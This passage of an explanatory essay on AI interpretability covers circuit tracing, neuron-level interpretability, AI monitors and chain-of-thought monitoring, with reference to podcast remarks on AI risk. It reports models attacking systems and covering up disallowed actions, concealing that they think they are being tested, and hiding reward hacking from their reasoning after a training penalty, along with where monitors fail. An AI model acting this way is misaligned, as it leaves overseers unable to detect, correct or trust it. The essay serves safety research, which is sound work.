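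Hassenfeld points out that this would take a lot of cooperation when there is so much money to be made. Samuel replies that societies have held back other technologies they considered dangerous, such as human cloning. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because no company or army was likely to fall behind its rivals by not cloning humans. Samuel also fears that governments will act only after a catastrophe, as they did after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

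Samuel was still "reasonably optimistic" but very worried about the direction of AI. If people would not slow down, she wanted them to at least think hard about the possible harms in advance and use regulation to prevent them.

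## What the episodes say about interpretability, and what research has found since

Samuel had doubts about interpretability and AI monitors, and Piper remarked that people cannot ask an AI about the risks of its own advice. These were reasonable guesses in July 2023, and researchers have since produced evidence on all three.

### Does a powerful AI have to be opaque?

Samuel said that AI systems are so complex that they can tell people things people could not easily work out themselves. She said there might therefore be "something almost inherent about lack of interpretability" in systems much more powerful than a human brain, according to the transcript on Podchaser. She could mean that a more powerful system has more parts to explain, which would make interpretability slow and expensive. Or she could mean that nobody can explain the parts in human terms, so more work would not help.

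Circuit tracing, a method that Anthropic published in March 2025, gives some evidence about the parts. It starts from a problem with neurons, the intermediate values in a network, like h1 and h2 in the nine-parameter example. In a large network, a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by studying a more readable stand-in for the model:

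1. The researchers train a stand-in for the model's blocks of neurons. It consists of "features", units that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as being in the middle of an acronym. Training pushes the stand-in to reproduce the neurons' output while using few features at a time. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features, but only around a hundred are typically active at each word or piece of a word.
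2. They choose one prompt and correct the stand-in's remaining errors on it, so that its output matches the original's exactly. They also hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words feed into the current one.
3. They draw a graph with arrows from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the output. Each arrow shows how strongly one feature influences another.
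4. They remove the features and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20 percent.
5. They return to the original model, strengthen or weaken a feature there, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows:

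input to feature t = Σ (activity of feature s × weight from s to t)

In a made-up example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, and another with an activity of 4 and a weight of −0.5 contributes −2, for a total of 1. Because the total is the sum of the contributions, the researchers can say how much each feature mattered.

In one test, a small language model was given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continued it with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model could hardly have memorised its acronym. In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these fed a feature for writing "DAG". Other features indicated that the text was in an acronym and that the N was already there. This is a better reply to the sceptics about GPT-4 and the eggs than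 another clever answer, because it shows how the model produced its answer.

The same graph shows a gap in the method. The word "National" had very little influence in it, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word works mainly by directing attention, which they had held fixed. Their method can trace what information moves from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

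Without the corrections for a particular prompt, the best stand-in for the small model chose the same next word as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest words. Even when the outputs match, the stand-in may use a different method from the original, just as two different sets of nine numbers can both compute "exclusive or". The researchers therefore need the last step. Its results generally agreed with the graphs, though Ameisen and colleagues report some deviations.

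Circuit tracing is therefore evidence that people can describe some parts of a language model in human terms, but it doesn't show whether anyone could do this for a whole model.

### Amodei, Cammarata and Lindsey on how far this can go

Dario Amodei published his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, a few weeks after his company, Anthropic, released circuit tracing. He hoped for something like an MRI for AI that could reveal a model's dangerous tendencies before release. He thought researchers would probably manage this within five to ten years but feared AI would become extremely powerful sooner. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027.

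In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published a more radical argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata thinks the field misread the early evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped publish. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the early work. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the design of such networks, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

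Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and could broadly interpret all of them. A smaller version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had neurons for many specific cars. If Samuel were right that more powerful systems are more opaque, the larger versions should have been harder to interpret. But an image model is far less powerful than a system that surpasses the human brain.

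The evidence from language models is less firm. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Around 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. The figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis" and treats the 90 percent as a rough guide.

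Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect a model's output. They describe a neuron that is active both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the Gospel of John. The subjects have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

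However, an explanation made of readable neurons can still be long. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested how this share changes with model size in 23 open models. It counted the neurons each model needs per word to predict text almost as well as it does with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has far more in total.

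This supports Samuel's point about complexity. As models grow, the full explanation of a single word involves more neurons, even if a person could interpret every one of them. It does not show that opacity makes the models powerful.

Jack Lindsey, who worked on circuit tracing, is less optimistic than Cammarata about explaining a whole model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety now or within 18 months. It also has more urgent behavior to explain, since Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

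Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with seven colleagues in December 2025, describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems and measuring the results.

Cammarata and Lindsey could both be right, since a researcher who can label most neurons may still be unable to say why a model attacked a computer system. Lindsey's change of plan is consistent with Amodei's goal for 2027, because detecting most problems doesn't require a complete account of the model. But Anthropic is now pursuing that goal with tools that explain only part of what a model does.

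### Can one AI watch another?

After Samuel expresses doubts about interpretability, Hassenfeld brings up using AI to watch for erratic behaviour in other AI. Samuel finds this "a little bit circular", because people would then have to ask whether the monitoring AI was tricking them too.

Anthropic now runs monitors of this kind in production. According to Lindsey, they build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. This gives them a chance of detecting something the model keeps out of its writing, which a monitor that checks only the writing could miss.

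*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make such translations, using two language models. The first receives numbers from inside the model being studied and writes a description of what they represent. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. If the numbers contain a guess about the user's occupation, for example, leaving it out of the description should make the reconstruction less accurate.

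Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

Samuel's objection applies literally to this method, since both translators start as copies of the model they are supposed to explain. Training directly rewards them only for reconstructing the numbers, not for being truthful or clear. In principle, they could fail in the same way as the boat, by earning a high score with descriptions that the second model interprets differently from a human reader.

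Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques. They also used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so they knew what an investigation should find. AI agents with the translations did better at finding the problem than agents using other methods.

A monitor doesn't have to be a language model, either. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it. A probe is usually a small classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and one this simple can't plan a deception. It can still be wrong, especially about kinds of cheating unlike the examples it learned from.

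These checks answer much of Samuel's objection. People do not have to trust a monitor's honesty if they can measure how often it is wrong. But this works only where they have another way to learn the truth, and the most worrying problems are those nobody has thought to test for.

Lindsey's team does not yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence. That standard is hard to meet. Suppose, for illustration, 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would miss 10 dangerous conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A company could use such a monitor to decide what to investigate, but would be unwise to rely on it alone to decide what is safe.

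### Can people ask an AI about the risks of its advice?

Anyone could ask ChatGPT about risks in 2023 and get a fluent reply, so Piper's remark that "we can't even ask the AI" probably means that the reply might have little to do with how the model had arrived at its advice. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something more to check.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of the model, includes a warning about relying on a model's written reasoning. It describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to that reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by cheating less, or by cheating just as much without writing about it.

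Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

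If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The hacks missing from the model's reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those that appeared in it would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most hacks still appeared in the reasoning, but a developer who relied on it alone would have thought the problem was shrinking.

This was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so the figures do not measure how often Argon hides its cheating. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

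Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting misbehavior than for ruling it out. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, a developer has good reason to investigate. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well, particularly when its training has penalized such admissions.

Models' written reasoning may also become less informative as they improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

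Even completely honest reasoning would only partly address Piper's concern, because the AI may not have considered the side effects that worried her. Its reasoning could then faithfully record how it reached the recommendation without mentioning the danger. People can ask it to look for risks, and it may find some, but they still need another way to check whether it has missed any.

### How much understanding is enough?

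Hassenfeld begins the second episode by asking how people can make AI do what they want when they understand so little about it. Both episodes mostly treat understanding as something researchers either have or lack, which leads to the question of whether they will ever understand AI. A narrower question is how much they need to understand for a particular use.

The broad question has an advantage for general systems such as ChatGPT. Nobody can list everything people will do with these systems, so their makers can't specify in advance all they need to understand. GPT-3's makers, for example, could hardly have listed its hidden ability to do arithmetic step by step. The broad question also makes it harder for a company to present one successful tool as proof that it understands its model.

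But the broad question makes partial progress look like failure. Researchers used circuit tracing to explain most of how a language model formed an acronym, though not the whole model. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system also usually needs a more specific answer. An employer, for example, needs to know whether hiring software marks down women, and can partly test this without looking inside the software, by changing a few words in a résumé and running it again.

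Other uses do require examining the model's internals. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who only asked the model questions could easily miss this. Examining the model's neurons helped reveal it, and the researchers did not need to understand the rest of the model.

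Hassenfeld's closing question, whether the risks of AI are worth it, is easier to answer for one use at a time. The hardest case is the one Piper describes, in which a government or company follows open-ended advice on important decisions. To judge a strange recommendation by looking inside the system, users would need to know which factors the system had used and which it had missed. That might require something close to the complete account that Lindsey's team has found so difficult to produce.
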